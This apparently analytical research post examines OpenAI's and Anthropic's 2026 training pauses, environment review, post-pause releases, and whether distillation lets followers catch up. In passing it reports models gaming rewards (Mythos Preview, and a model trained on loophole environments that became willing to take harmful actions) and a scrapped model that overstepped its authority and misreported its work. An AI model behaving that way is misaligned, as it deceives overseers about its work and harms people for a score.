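OpenAI's products stayed available during both pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on them continued during the August pause, and Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the September pause affected only internal research and development. During the September pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. The company could therefore keep collecting usage logs, including logs from the newly released models.

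The pauses mainly interrupted the use of data to improve models. In September, OpenAI also lost some data, because agents need tools to produce the recorded attempts that later models learn from. Because it lost at most 11 days of attempts, it could probably replace them quickly.

### Anthropic's month without new environments

The April freeze got less attention than the summer pauses, but it is more relevant to the data loop because it interrupted the supply of new training tasks. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than ever. An automated system reviewed all of them, but staff had to decide what to do about each one it flagged, and faulty environments were arriving faster than they could be fixed or removed. In February, the company had already discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model had begun to game its rewards.

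During the freeze, staff rebuilt the review process and the system that runs the environments. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. They returned these environments to use only after fixing them.

Anthropic's bottleneck that spring was therefore checking environments, and a month without new ones gave the checkers time to catch up. A developer that stops adding data loses some new tasks but may end up with a better collection. The benefit could be considerable, since Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments with known loopholes and found that the model became willing to take harmful actions for a higher score. The benefit would shrink over a long pause, because the backlog would eventually run out. Anthropic gives no figures for how the freeze affected its later models' capabilities.

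### What happened afterwards

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, days after restarting its largest run. It then scrapped the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authority and how it reported on its work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than seven weeks after training resumed.

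OpenAI was still near the front on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, reports these scores along with complaints from early users. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, said it was OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 to show no obvious progress. But Astra was much cheaper to run than Fable 5.2, at about $4 per task compared with $26.54. It was also the first public model that OpenAI rated "High" for AI self-improvement, according to the system card that Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

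Release dates don't reveal a delay either. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of one another. Companies often time releases in response to rivals, so a model's release date may be a poor guide to when it was ready.

### Why these pauses can't measure catch-up

The pauses' expected effect on OpenAI's score is tiny. At 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, two weeks of progress are worth about 0.6 points and 11 days about 0.5. If OpenAI had made no progress during either pause and had recovered none of the lost progress since, its score would now be about one point lower. Much of its work continued, so the expected loss is smaller than that.

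If new models typically score within 2 points of the trend, a lasting delay would have to lower a model's score by about 4 points to stand out. Since progress is 1.25 points a month, a complete halt would have to last at least three months, even if developers made up none of the lost progress afterwards. If they made up half, it would have to last more than six months. The 2-point scatter is an assumption, but an 11-day pause would not be visible with any plausible figure.

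Other changes would obscure even a larger effect. OpenAI says that its new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that the models no longer had internet access when training resumed in October. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training for a time to help. If progress slowed afterwards, these changes could have caused it even if no data were missing. If it sped up, the companies might have been finishing work that was nearly complete when they stopped.

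Developers could measure catch-up much better from their own records. They would need the pre-pause training schedule, and scores on a fixed set of private tests for model copies saved before and after the pause. They would also need to know when each batch of tasks, attempts and logs arrived, which model produced it and which training run used it. They could then train two identical small models, one on the data available when the pause began and the other on the data available when it ended. The difference between the two models' scores would show how much useful data had built up during the pause.

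To estimate what the pause prevented, researchers could use the test described earlier to compare tasks from the first model trained after the pause with tasks from its predecessor. A large advantage for the newer model's tasks would mean that the pause had delayed something valuable.

Outsiders would have to check such figures, because a company that wants to look responsible or competitive has reason to report them selectively. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) that it is always hard to tell from outside whether a laboratory is sincere about pausing. But METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, have already examined OpenAI's internal systems for security weaknesses in a pilot review, and a similar arrangement could cover training records.

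### What followers gain from a stronger model

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China in AI by four to eight months. This is also a rough guide to how far open models trail closed ones, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. However, the size of a lag doesn't show how fast a follower is catching up, because a follower that stays six months behind is moving at the leader's pace.

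Followers have help that the leader lacks. They can buy better chips than the leader had at the same stage, read published research, and train on the output of stronger models. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax illicitly trained models on the output of Anthropic's own. The publication Transformer, which reports the allegation, says this kind of distillation can effectively multiply a smaller company's compute severalfold.

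A fourfold gain would be worth a good deal. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold growth in effective compute, it would add

6.5 × ln(4) ≈ 9 points,

or about seven months of progress at the frontier. That is similar to the estimated lead, so distillation could plausibly help followers stay within months of the leaders while using much less compute. The agreement is weak evidence, though. "Severalfold" could mean three or eight, and Transformer applies it to distillation in general, not to a measured gain at the three companies. Anthropic also competes with them, so its allegation needs independent confirmation.

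The experiments by Yue and colleagues also suggest that a stronger teacher matters, since distillation extended what a model could do and reinforcement learning mostly didn't. But a follower can learn only so much from the leader's current model. After that, it needs a better model to copy or has to make its own progress.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

A developer that paused alone could use the same help, but only after others had passed it. Suppose it leads the best open models by six months, and they keep improving at their usual pace. After a three-month pause, they would still be behind its model, so training on their outputs would help it little. After a 12-month pause, they would be six months ahead, and it could train on their outputs freely. Closed rivals might pass it much sooner, but they try to stop others from training on their outputs. OpenAI says in the system card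 for GPT-6.2 that it has strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation.

Copying would therefore bring a developer that paused alone back near the frontier, but not necessarily into the lead. eWeek quotes Hobbhahn as saying that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race", and Nick Moës of The Future Society as warning that OpenAI could end up "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down alone. The events of late 2026 don't test these predictions because OpenAI's pauses were too short.

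After a pause by every developer, none would have a stronger model to copy, but each could still train on the outputs of rivals at its own level. This might give them a small, one-time gain, because each company's model carries some information from that company's own logs and expert-made tasks.

The speed at which followers catch up today is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after a general pause. Followers are reproducing something that already works, and they can often query the working model. A leader restarting after a pause would have better chips and perhaps better methods, but would have to find out for itself which data the next model needs.

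A general pause could also let followers catch up with the leaders. If the rules stopped only training beyond the current frontier and left existing models on sale, companies behind the frontier could keep training on the leaders' outputs until they reached it. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year. More developers would start from the same point when the pause ended, and each would have less of a lead and so less time for caution.
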